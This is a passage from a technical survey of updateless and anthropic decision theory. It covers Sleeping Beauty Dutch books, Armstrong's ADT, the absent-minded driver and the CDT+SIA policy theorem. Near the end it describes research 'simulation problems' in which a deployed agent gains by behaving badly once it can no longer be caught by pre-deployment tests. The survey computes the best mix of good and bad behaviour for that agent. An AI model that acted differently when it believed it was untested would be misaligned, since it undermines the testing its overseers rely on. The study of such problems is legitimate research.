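The Sunday bet is worth +1 on average, so she accepts it. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. That could happen in three of the four cases, all equally probable, and in two of those three she also wakes in a black room. Because black and white play the same role in the set-up, accepting now is strong evidence that she accepts in a black room too. A follower of EDT therefore assigns probability 2/3 to gaining 18 and 1/3 to losing 24, for an expected gain of 4. She accepts, and she accepts in a black room for the same reason.

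Conitzer attributes the mistake to a biased selection of cases. Seeing white rules out only one of the three cases that contain a black room, the one where accepting in the black room loses money. A Beauty who follows CDT ignores the black room, expects 2/3 × 33 = 22 from a bet that costs 24, and declines. A Beauty who chooses by policy also declines, because the expected value of accepting on every waking, calculated in advance, is 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. Both keep the Sunday bet and its average gain of 1.

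The argument depends on treating a choice in one room as evidence about a choice in a room of a different colour. *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers* describes a 2024 draft by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer that avoids the loss by assuming that choosing on one observation gives no evidence about choices on others. Conitzer had considered this assumption in 2015 and found it unattractive. If Beauty learned from a brain scan that room colour has no influence on her decisions, it would be odd for her to ignore the connection between her choices. The loss also remains if she is only 99% sure that she would choose the same way in both rooms.

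The bookmaker needs no information that Beauty lacks. He can sleep and forget just as she does, and she can know his whole strategy in advance. The loss doesn't require amnesia either, because two psychological twins with a joint account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black, lose in the same way. Conitzer admits that a loss shared by two people is weaker evidence of irrationality than a loss by one.

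These arguments raise problems for both EDT and CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, construct a Dutch book against CDT. Some philosophers doubt that such losses prove anything. Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, considers a game in which followers of CDT each lose $5 while followers of EDT gain $5 on average. He replies that players were matched with followers of the same theory, so the two groups did not have the same opportunities. A follower of CDT who had acted differently against the same opponent would have done even worse.

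### The defence of updating

DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends the combination that does worst in these examples, EDT together with SIA or a version of SSA that counts all observers. He considers a book of bets adapted from Rachael Briggs. In round numbers, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. Each time she wakes, she is offered another bet that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. On waking she gives tails a probability of 2/3 and, as a follower of EDT, counts the winnings on tails twice. She therefore values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$19) + 2/3 × $12, or about $1.67. If she takes every bet, she loses $2 however the coin lands.

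DiGiovanni argues that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, EDT recommends committing to the Sunday bet alone, which avoids the sure loss. If she can't, she wakes up with real evidence for tails and a bet that looks good on that evidence, whether or not she took the earlier one. The sequence of bets loses money, but that doesn't show that this choice is wrong, because she is no longer in the ex ante position and the outcome in which the coin landed the other way does not exist. On his view, an agent can endorse a rule for updating and also commit, when it has the chance, to acts that the rule would not later recommend.

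An older dispute concerns whether losses suffered only by agents who cannot bind themselves should count against a theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that they should not. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, finds that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and suggests rejecting it. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the same recommendations but treats them as something like cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory. That would explain why breaking with an earlier plan can seem like a fault even when it isn't a miscalculation.

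DiGiovanni also argues that beliefs should be judged by evidence, not by betting results. The sure loss depends on Beauty following EDT and caring equally about her other wakings. If it were a reason to give up SIA, her view of how the coin landed would have to depend on her decision theory and her degree of altruism, which he finds bizarrely ad hoc. He asks whether someone who faced only one decision in their life, and could not be Dutch-booked, should regard all beliefs as equally good.

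He offers an independent argument for updating. The probability of making observation x in a world w is

P(I observe x | w) = P(I exist | w) × n(x, w)/n(w),

where n(x, w) is the number of observers in w who observe x, and n(w) is the number of all observers in w. The fraction comes from assuming that, if I exist, I am equally likely to be any observer there. If my existence is equally probable in every world, the result is SSA. If it is more probable in proportion to the number of observers, n(w) cancels and the result is SIA. The assumption behind the fraction is open to dispute, as DiGiovanni allows, but the argument doesn't mention bets.

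Refusing to update can also go wrong by ex ante standards. In a case that DiGiovanni adapts, God chooses one of ten people at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Suppose everyone in red may take a bet that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If a selfish person in red does not update on her jacket because somebody was bound to get one, she values the bet at 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2. Before the jackets appeared, she had only a 5% chance of winning and a 50% chance of losing, so accepting was worth −$0.25. Under SIA, the probability of heads is 1/11, so she should decline. She should also decline under UDT, so the example counts only against a position that drops anthropic updating but still chooses one act at a time.

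### Dai's replies

In the discussion of DiGiovanni's essay, Dai answered that an agent often can't write a detailed plan in advance, because its later self will be better placed to work out what to do. The agent would then want to make its later self updateless. Such agents pass the trait on to their successors, so in the long run almost nobody will update on anthropic evidence. Dai found it strange that a correct way of forming beliefs should be so rare. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their predecessors bound them not to, whereas nobody has bound him. Dai granted that this might be consistent if anthropic updating is right for people with indexical values, meaning values that single out oneself.

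Dai's other reply is a stronger challenge to the idea that only actual commitments matter. Suppose someone resolves today that, if the case for UDT ever convinces her, she will become updateless relative to today's prior. Once convinced, she might notice that she would have made the same resolution at fifteen if she had known about the theory. She could call her failure to do so an accident and act as if she had made it. He sees nothing to prevent this, and no reason why the prior she chose should be the natural stopping point. DiGiovanni answers that there is no accident to correct, because updating was a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which she doesn't share.

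The two sides disagree partly about what an agent is. DiGiovanni takes it to be a particular physical thing that is deciding now, and sees no reason to regard similar things elsewhere as the same agent. In UDT, the agent is an algorithm with many instances. Dai did not claim to have settled the matter. He pointed out that a human mind doesn't run a decision theory with a fixed utility function that could specify the right prior, and he did not know what further philosophy would recommend.

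A comment on *SUDT*, an essay about the simple version of the theory, recasts the conflict as a disagreement about values. An agent that is indifferent among outcomes the deciding observer does not experience will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, whether it follows UDT or updates. On this view, DiGiovanni and a follower of UDT could agree on all the probabilities and differ only in whether they care about the world where Omega pays.

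### Four reasons to act as UDT recommends

Stastny separates four reasons for adopting UDT's recommendations that people often run together. Three of them start from whatever decision theory the agent already has:

| Reason | Does it apply without an earlier commitment? | Can a follower of CDT use it? | Does it extend to mathematical facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing in advance is useful | No | Yes | Yes, if they were unknown at the time |
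| The agent cares about worlds it does not observe | Yes | No | Hardly |
| The agent may be a simulation | Yes | Yes | Unclear |

The least controversial reason to choose before observing is that commitment is useful, and DiGiovanni accepts it. But this reason doesn't apply to someone who first hears of Omega when Omega asks for the money. Whether commitment leads an agent to pay also depends on the decision theory it started from. If Omega made its prediction before the agent committed itself, an agent that started from CDT will not pay, because its commitment could not have caused the prediction, while one that started from EDT may still pay, because its commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

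An agent that cares about unobserved worlds has a reason to pay even without a prior commitment, provided it thinks there is, or might be, a world where the coin landed the other way. Caring about a world where a known digit of π is different is much harder, because no such world is possible. Paying because one might be a simulation also has problems, since it requires doubting Omega's honest report of the coin, and a low-compute simulation of a complicated agent may not choose as the agent would.

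The remaining reason to adopt UDT is dissatisfaction with every alternative. Stastny thinks the case for UDT is persuasive mainly because updateful theories rely on anthropic probabilities, which depend on doubtful stories about how an observer comes to be one person and not another, and which lead to Dutch books. Someone persuaded by this can adopt UDT directly, but must then find a prior and decide how much mathematics to treat as unknown. Stastny leaves open whether anthropic probabilities can be reconciled with updateful choice.

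## Betting odds without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) applies updateless choice to problems about copies and observers without using anthropic probabilities. An agent that follows it uses only things that people who answer 1/2 and people who answer 1/3 agree on: the probability of each world as an outsider would judge it, what the agent wants, which agents are identical, and the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility. Armstrong regards ADT as the anthropic version of UDT.

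He skips the question of which observer the agent is because an answer would not tell the agent what to do. A Beauty who follows SSA and EDT generally makes the same choices as one who follows SIA and CDT, so nobody could work out her probabilities from her behaviour. He also thinks that Dutch book arguments fail to separate SSA from SIA, because each one assumes something about how much Beauty, at each waking, cares about what happens to her at the others. These arguments are among the main reasons for thinking that uncertainty must take the form of probability, so he takes their failure here as a strong sign that probability is the wrong tool.

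### Three principles

Armstrong derives Beauty's choices from three principles, which he ranks from most to least intuitive. The first, anthropic diachronic consistency, is that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, unless its future copy does not remember the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty might leave money in escrow, make a public promise or, if she is a program, rewrite her own decision procedure. On Sunday she can commit herself to decisions at both later wakings, but on Monday she cannot commit herself to a decision on Tuesday, because by then she will have forgotten the commitment.

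The second principle, "irrelevant outside details", is that agents who face the same choices with the same consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however their situation came about. Armstrong imagines a second potion that makes Beauty forget everything before Monday, and a seller who offers to restore those memories just long enough to help her decide. It seems she should not pay, since nothing she would remember is relevant to the choice. The principle is needed for the version of the puzzle with no original Beauty, in which an "incubator" creates one person or two. Nobody existed beforehand to make a commitment, but under the principle the people it creates should act as though somebody had made one. Anyone who thinks that only actual commitments are binding can accept the first principle and reject this one.

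The third principle, irrelevant inside details, covers selfish agents. Two identical copies who face the same offer must both accept or both decline, so Armstrong calls their decisions linked. Under the principle, agents should decide the same way in any two situations that have the same set-up, the same linked outcomes and the same utilities for each agent. A follower of CDT can object that this assumes EDT. Armstrong replies that even she would want other people, and her own later copies, to act on the principle, so selfish agents could think of it as a deal. But nobody has actually made this deal, so it is open to the same doubt as a commitment that nobody made.

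### What Beauty should pay for a coupon

Suppose each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin fell tails. (The seller is a machine so that an altruistic Beauty need not worry about its losses.) On Sunday, she works out which policy she would like her later selves to follow and commits to it.

If she adds up the gains from all her wakings, a policy of buying is worth

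1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive when x is below 2/3, so she should buy at any price under about 67p. If she averages over her wakings instead, the two purchases on tails count as one, and the policy is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x.

The Beauty who averages should buy only below 50p. At a price of 60p, she expects to lose 10p, while the Beauty who adds expects to gain 10p. Their price limits, 1/2 for averaging and 2/3 for adding, equal the probabilities of tails under SSA and SIA respectively, although neither calculation used any probability other than the coin's.

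Several kinds of agent add up their gains. One is devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, and spends all her winnings on it. Another is a total utilitarian, who values the sum of everybody's welfare. A Beauty who is selfish towards the rest of the world also adds up her gains, provided she does not mind which of her wakings gets the money. An average utilitarian, who values welfare per person, averages the gains instead. For this purpose, Armstrong counts two wakings that cannot remember each other as two people.

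Beauty's average also depends on who else it includes. If it includes N people outside the experiment, buying raises it by 2(1 − x)/(N + 2) on tails and lowers it by x/(N + 1) on heads. She should therefore buy at any price x below 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4). That limit is 50p if N is 0, 60p if N is 2, and just under 67p if N is very large. Armstrong notes that this closely resembles the reference class problem under SSA, where the answer changes as the class grows. In this problem the match is exact, because the formula also gives the probability of tails under SSA when the reference class contains the same N outsiders. The choice of whose welfare to count thus replaces the arbitrary choice of which observers to reason over. For example, Bostrom's reference class with two extra waking periods gives heads a probability of 2/5 and tails 3/5, which corresponds to the 60p limit.

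### Selfish buyers

Identical agents can want different things. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who both put "my country" first but live in different countries. Selfish copies are in the same position, since each wants everything for "me". Armstrong's first principle applies only where the later copy shares the earlier one's preferences, so for selfish copies he has to rely on the third.

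He also finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. In the incubator version, call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one. A physically selfish Beauty cares about one particular body, so a world in which only Snow White exists is worth nothing to her. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whoever has her mind in that world, but on tails, when both exist, she cares only about herself. The value of a policy of buying is then:

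| World | Probability | Adds gains | Averages gains | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2(1 − x) | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Buys below | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

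The physically selfish Beauty's expected value is half the total utilitarian's. Halving every utility doesn't change any choice, so the two pay the same price. The factor of two matters only for people with mixed motives, because total utilitarian motives then move the price towards 2/3 more than physically selfish motives do.

The physically selfish column includes a world in which Beauty does not exist, which is awkward because anyone deciding whether to buy a coupon knows that she exists. Armstrong acknowledges that it is unclear whether a person can reason from behind a veil of ignorance that hides even her own existence. He thinks selfishness is not a stable concept, because agents able to change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. He would rather start with an agent's preferences and infer a notion of identity from them than derive her preferences from a theory of identity.

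### Agents that are not identical

So far each copy has known that the others must choose as she does. For agents who merely resemble one another, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if two agents who both believe it reach decisions that make it true.

Suppose both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma believe that they will choose alike. Each then cooperates, as the two identical programs did, so the belief comes true. If both instead believe that they will choose differently, each expects to do best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and the belief is false. An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings, like the first, and adopts one with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds, using the probabilities an outsider would give to the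 worlds.

In the coupon problem, suppose that the two buyers serve the same impersonal cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5p more to her. They can safely assume that they will act alike if the price is below £2/3 or more than 5p above £2/3. Within that 5p band, making the assumption can cause it to be false, because it may lead a buyer who likes the colour to accept and one who doesn't to decline.

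Armstrong makes a weaker claim for this part of the theory than for the part about identical copies. He offers it as a practical way to secure certain gains, and does not argue that rationality requires it. Two agents can often choose among several self-confirming linkings, and even CDT amounts to one, in which each agent assumes that the other decides independently. If the agents prefer different linkings, they have to bargain. Armstrong assumes an agreed way of dividing the gains, and UDT1.1 also leaves this bargaining problem unsolved.

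### From probability to value

Two Beauties can agree about the coin, the drug and the rules of the bet, and still pay different prices because they value the results differently. If they argue about the right odds, they are then at least partly arguing about values. Dai drew this conclusion for UDT in general, writing that it "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems" in a discussion of the presumptuous philosopher, a puzzle about universes of very different sizes.

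He saw three ways to respond. Someone with firm views about evidence and weak ones about ethics could adjust her ethics to fit. If she is sure that Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/3, for instance, she might conclude that gains to separate copies should be added together. Someone with firm ethical views could instead let them determine her probabilities. A third person could decide that beliefs and values should not be so closely connected, and that the approach is mistaken. Dai had wavered between the first two.

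The most Beauty should pay for a coupon depends on the rules of the bet as well as her values. Suppose she adds up her gains, and the machine honours only Monday's coupon. One purchase then counts whichever way the coin lands, so she should pay no more than 50p, even though her values and her view of the coin haven't changed.

Armstrong applies the same treatment to the Doomsday argument, which he traces to a 1983 paper by Brandon Carter and W. H. McCrea. Suppose the number of humans who ever live will be either 200 billion or 2 trillion, with equal prior probability. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, a person's early place in the order of births is ten times as likely if the total is 200 billion, so the smaller total gets a probability of 10/11 and humanity probably has a short future. SIA cancels this effect because the larger total contains ten times as many people she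 might be.

Armstrong turns the argument into a decision by supposing that an event X would ensure humanity's survival and the larger total population, while an unrelated event Y has the same probability. An agent can choose a coupon that pays £1 on X or one that pays £1 on Y. A total utilitarian values the two equally. An average utilitarian prefers the coupon on Y, because the coupon on X pays only in the larger population, where £1 adds less to the average. If each event has a probability of 1/2, the coupon on Y is worth 5.5 times as much to her as the coupon on X.

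She looks like someone who expects humanity to die out soon, but she gives survival the same 1/2 as everyone else. The factor of ten that SSA would put into her beliefs appears instead in how much she values a pound in each world. Armstrong concludes that people have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants. This follows for anyone who has given up anthropic probabilities, but a person who accepts SSA as a rule for belief will still think the end is probably near, whatever coupons she chooses.

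### What should a copied person expect to see?

Someone about to enter a copying machine may want to know what she will see when she comes out, and she can't learn that from a list of coupon prices. One of Dai's critics complained that UDT mostly hides this problem. The critic argued that a person who takes part in many copying experiments will end up having observed some frequency of outcomes, and that this frequency seems to be a matter of fact. It might depend on the algorithm in her brain, or even on the thickness of the silicon in the computers that run her copies, but the critic could not accept that it depended on anybody's ethics.

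One reply is that there is nothing to know beyond which copies will remember which frequencies, and an outsider who understands the experiment can list that. Asking which frequency "she" will observe presupposes that one of the copies is specially her. Armstrong similarly points out that once there are copies, "I expect to see this" and "I expect someone exactly identical to me to see this" are hard to tell apart, which makes a degree of belief ambiguous.

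Dai's own reply was a thought experiment meant to show that remembered frequencies can be a poor guide to action. In each round, an experimenter takes a subject, A, and makes two copies, B and C. All three guess whether they are A without seeing their labels, and then learn the answer. The experimenter then copies each of them again and gives a cake to every new copy whose original guessed correctly. He deletes everyone except A, who goes on to the next round. After many rounds, the only survivor remembers having been A every time. Yet "not A" was the better guess throughout, because it earned two cakes per round instead of one.

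The critic thought that deleting people to change the frequency was cheating. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and kills the subject the first time it lands heads, all the survivors remember only tails, but before each toss the subject should surely have expected heads half the time. If one counts everyone in Dai's experiment who ever learned a label, a third of them learned that they were A, which fits the better guess. The critic admitted that this way of counting might also be wrong. With UDT, the subject can decide how to guess without knowing which count is correct, but this doesn't prove that no count is correct.

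Another participant tried to ground expectations in the prior, arguing that some copies of any person have seen wild coincidences all their lives, but they have so little weight in her prior that she is right to expect an orderly world. The critic asked where this prior was supposed to exist. If it is in her head, she could seemingly win the lottery by editing it, and if it is out in the world, it is an unexplained substance that makes some copies more real than others. Dai had the same difficulty saying what the weights on universes measure.

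### Why selfishness is hard for an updateless agent

UDT's utility function applies to whole histories, and nothing in a history marks one of two identical people as "me". In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent anyway.

The first is to make the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any real computer to run. The second is for the designers to give the agent, when they create it, a fixed utility function over histories that includes a detailed description of the agent. The third is to let the agent's values change as it learns. It begins by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

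Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, though beforehand they would want to change themselves so that they would pay. Dai gives a simpler example of this conflict for the first kind. An egoist is about to enter a copying machine, after which one of the two copies must choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist wants that copy to choose the two units for the other, but the copy is still an egoist and takes the one unit for itself.

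The second design avoids the conflict, and UDT allows an agent to value its copies unequally. The agent's designers could, for example, specify a preference for whichever copy wakes in the left-hand room, and both copies would then work for that copy's benefit. UDT rules out only preferences whose beneficiary depends on which copy is deciding, and human selfishness seems to be a preference of this sort. The second design also doesn't explain how people become selfish, since nobody is born with a detailed description of themselves in their brain.

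A commenter on the essay suggested that people may not need a description, because they can point to themselves. A computer can store an address in its own memory, and the address keeps referring to the right data as long as it stays in that machine. This may well explain how an ordinary person can be selfish without a description. But if someone duplicates the machine, the same address refers to different data in each copy, so the two copies again have different goals.

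Dai sees several options for a selfish person who comes to accept UDT. She could freeze her current values, with a description of her present self built in. She could decide that letting observations change her values was an error and undo the changes, although undoing all of them would leave her no longer selfish. Or she could keep a decision theory she regards as irrational, perhaps because she values having one that is not too alien to her. Dai does not know which she should choose, and he suspects that selfishness raises as many hard philosophical problems as altruism does.

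## When anthropic probabilities yield the same policy

Under ADT, the most Beauty would pay for a coupon matched the odds under SIA or SSA, although she used neither. Game theorists had found a more general match in 1997, while debating the problem of a driver who cannot remember how many exits he has passed.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he drives past both he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

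He therefore can't plan to do different things at the two exits. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit he reaches, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The ex ante value of this policy is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An updateless driver who can randomise adopts this policy and sticks to it.

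The difficulty comes when a driver with this plan reaches an exit and reconsiders. Under SIA, he weights each exit by how often he expects to be there. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability p, so the weights are 1 to p. With p = 2/3, he gives 3/5 to being at the first exit and 2/5 to being at the second. Suppose he assumes that whatever he now chooses will apply at both exits. Continuing with a new probability q is then worth

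3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

This has a maximum of 1.8 at q = 1/3, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. He wants to abandon the plan, although he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. The only plan he would not want to abandon in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only about 1.19 ex ante.

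The driver double-counts, much like the decider in Psy-Kosh's problem. The value he assigns to being at the first exit already includes what he will do at the second, but he then counts the second exit again by adding the possibility that he is there now.

### Changing one choice at a time

A follower of CDT assumes that his choice affects only the exit where he is, and that he will follow the plan at any other. Leaving gets him 4 at the second exit and nothing at the first, so it is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. If he continues from the first exit, he reaches the second, where the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is therefore also worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5, so he has no reason to deviate from the plan.

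This is not a coincidence. For any p, the advantage of continuing over leaving, using the weights 1 and p, is

1 × (4 − 3p) + p × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6p.

This is also the derivative of the ex ante value, 4p − 3p². CDT combined with SIA therefore measures whether a small change in the policy would improve it, and no small change improves the best policy.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry concluded that there was no paradox, only different considerations at the planning stage and at the exit. Piccione and Rubinstein found both ways of reasoning at the exit appealing and neither universally valid. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they explained that they had aimed to expose major problems in the usual model of forgetful agents.

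The match between CDT and the best plan depends on SIA. A driver who follows SSA divides the probability of each whole trip among the exits he reaches on it. With p = 2/3, he gives 2/3 to being at the first exit, so continuing is worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, and if he follows CDT he would deviate from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered this way of forming beliefs reasonable, but showed that it can lose money. Their example, published three years before Elga's paper, has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. At every waking, the agent would accept a bet that gains $1.10 if there is one waking and loses $1 if there are two. The agent therefore gains $1.10 half the time and loses $2 the other half.

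The match also depends on randomising. If a driver who can't randomise plans to continue, he gives each exit a probability of 1/2. Leaving then looks worth 2 and continuing worth 1, so he leaves instead. If he plans to leave, he knows that he is at the first exit and that continuing just once would get him home, so he continues instead. He can't stick to either plan, whereas a UDT agent with the same two options always continues, because that policy is worth 1 and always leaving is worth 0.

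### Taylor's theorem

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) extended the connection to UDT. A memoryless Cartesian environment starts in a fixed state and moves from state to state until it reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. In every other state, the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

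The environment is memoryless because the agent's action may be random but depends only on its current observation. It is Cartesian because the agent is separate from its surroundings and affects them only through its actions. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit this description if the predictor simulates the agent, since the simulation is then another state with the same observation. Taylor also assumes that the expected number of steps is finite.

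A UDT policy is one with the highest expected utility from the initial state. A CDT+SIA policy is one that passes a test at each observation. Let F(s) be the expected number of times that an agent following the policy visits state s. Let Q(s, a) be the expected utility of taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The value of a on observation o is

V(o, a) = Σ F(s) × Q(s, a),

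where the sum runs over the states that produce o. Dividing the weights F(s) by their total would turn them into SIA probabilities without changing which action is best. The policy passes if every action it might take on o has the highest value of V.

Taylor proves that every UDT policy passes. Suppose a policy fails because it sometimes takes a on observation o, although another action, b, has a higher value. Moving a small probability ε from a to b gives the agent, at each visit to a state s that produces o, a chance ε of taking b where it would have taken a. Each such switch changes the expected utility by Q(s, b) − Q(s, a). Adding up the expected visits gives a total change of about ε × [V(o, b) − V(o, a)], since runs with more than one switch contribute only terms of order ε², which are negligible when ε is small. The new policy therefore has higher expected utility, so the original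 was not a UDT policy.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved essentially the same result, as a comment on Taylor's essay points out. In both versions, SIA gives the right weights because a policy change takes effect once at each instance.

Another comment gives a parallel result for EDT and a version of SSA whose reference class contains only instances with the current observation. If a history contains n such instances, SSA assigns each of them 1/n of the history's probability, while EDT evaluates the choice by the combined results of all n. The two factors cancel, leaving the ex ante value. A reader asked whether splitting the probability and adding it back together had any point. The commenter replied that the splitting gives EDT the self-locating beliefs people expect it to have, but is mathematically "nonsense". The result doesn't cover cases in which a choice on one observation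 is evidence about choices on another, as with the white and black rooms in Conitzer's Dutch book.

### Policies that pass without being best

The converse of Taylor's theorem fails because the test covers only small changes. Suppose the driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. Always continuing is best. But if he plans always to leave, he knows on reaching an exit that it is the first one. Continuing just this once would take him to the second exit, where he expects to leave and get 0, so he leaves at the first and gets 1.

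Continuing with probability 1/4 also passes the test, because continuing and leaving then look equally good. Yet its ex ante value, 7/8, is the lowest of any policy. The driver at the two intersections is like two players in a coordination game, neither of whom can gain by changing course alone. UDT avoids choosing this policy because it compares whole policies.

Using the test to choose a policy is also circular. The weights F(s) depend on the policy, so an agent needs a policy in mind before it can calculate the probability that it is at each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's standard theory, the possible states of the world do not depend on the agent's acts. Being at the second exit does depend on them. One possible response to the paradox is to stop using beliefs of this kind to maximise expected utility.

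### Predictors that do not run copies

Many predictions and correlated choices do not involve exact copies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether an agent that follows CDT can still reach the best policy by having suitable beliefs about who it might be. In their first example, Newcomb's problem, if the agent gives probability 1/2 to being the predictor's simulation, CDT favours taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

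In their general model, a problem contains "dependants", such as predictors or twins, whose policies are functions of the agent's policy. They calculate ex ante value as EDT would, by treating the agent's policy as evidence about the policies of its dependants. What CDT can achieve depends on the form of these functions:

| How dependants' policies vary with the agent's | Beliefs that the agent adopts | What follows |
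|---|---|---|
| As polynomials with no negative coefficients | SIA, as if each dependant ran a fixed number of simulations of the agent | Every ex ante optimal policy passes the CDT test |
| Continuously | SIA in a series of ever closer simulation models | Some series of passing policies approaches the ex ante optimal ones |
| Smoothly enough to have derivatives | SIA, with each dependant weighted by how strongly it responds to the agent's policy | Every ex ante optimal policy passes |
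| With sudden jumps | Any rule that meets two mild conditions | In some problems, the only optimal policy fails |

One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with an amnesia drug in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. Dorothea thinks if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

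Theodora would behave exactly this way if she simulated Dorothea three times at each waking, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations of her and one original, so under SIA she has a 6/7 probability of being simulated. Three policies then pass the CDT test: never cooperating, cooperating with probability about 0.36, and cooperating with probability about 0.88. The third policy is the best ex ante, and the second is the worst.

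In another version, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, and Theodora's probability of cooperating is the square root of 0.8p + 0.1. No finite number of simulations reproduces a square root exactly. Cooper and colleagues handle this case with a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding. It multiplies each dependant's SIA weight by a number that reflects how quickly the dependant's policy shifts with the agent's, and translates the agent's action into a corresponding response by the dependant. With one valid choice of weights, Dorothea assigns probability 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. Cooperating is then worth 1/6 more to her than defecting, so she always cooperates, which is the best policy ex ante.

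The mild conditions in the table require an agent to give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur. The agent must also think that, if it is such a copy, choosing an action makes the copy more likely to take it. Cooper and colleagues prove that no rule meeting these conditions works for every problem with sudden jumps. They also show that they need to assume that dependants randomise independently each time they act.

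Even where the generalised rule works, its output is hard to regard as ordinary belief. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the same problem and approve the same policies but give different probabilities of being the twin. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

### Searching for a good policy

An agent with many possible observations may be unable to find its best policy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that finding it means maximising a polynomial, which is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They therefore look for policies that pass the CDT+SIA test, meaning that no small change to the policy improves it.

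The 61 test problems are of three kinds. In the simulation problems, someone tests an agent before deploying it, and the agent cannot tell testing from deployment. The detection problems resemble a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. They model systems that must delete data about unsuitable candidates. The rest are random decision trees.

In a simulation problem, an agent gets 10 for behaving badly once deployed, 1 for behaving well once deployed, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. It may face up to two tests before deployment. If each occurs with probability 4/5, the ex ante value of behaving well with probability g is (0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²) × (10 − 9g). The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth only 2, but it also meets the CDT+SIA condition.

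Tewolde and colleagues compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes, with several methods that improve a policy in small steps. These include gradient descent, a more adaptive variant called AMSGrad, and regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better so far. Most runs had a four-hour limit.

| Method | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it matched the best value any method found |
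|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

On a simulation problem with about 4 million nodes, regret matching+ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad took 21 minutes and gradient descent took 45 minutes. AMSGrad converged most often, but its results come from the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching needs no tuning.

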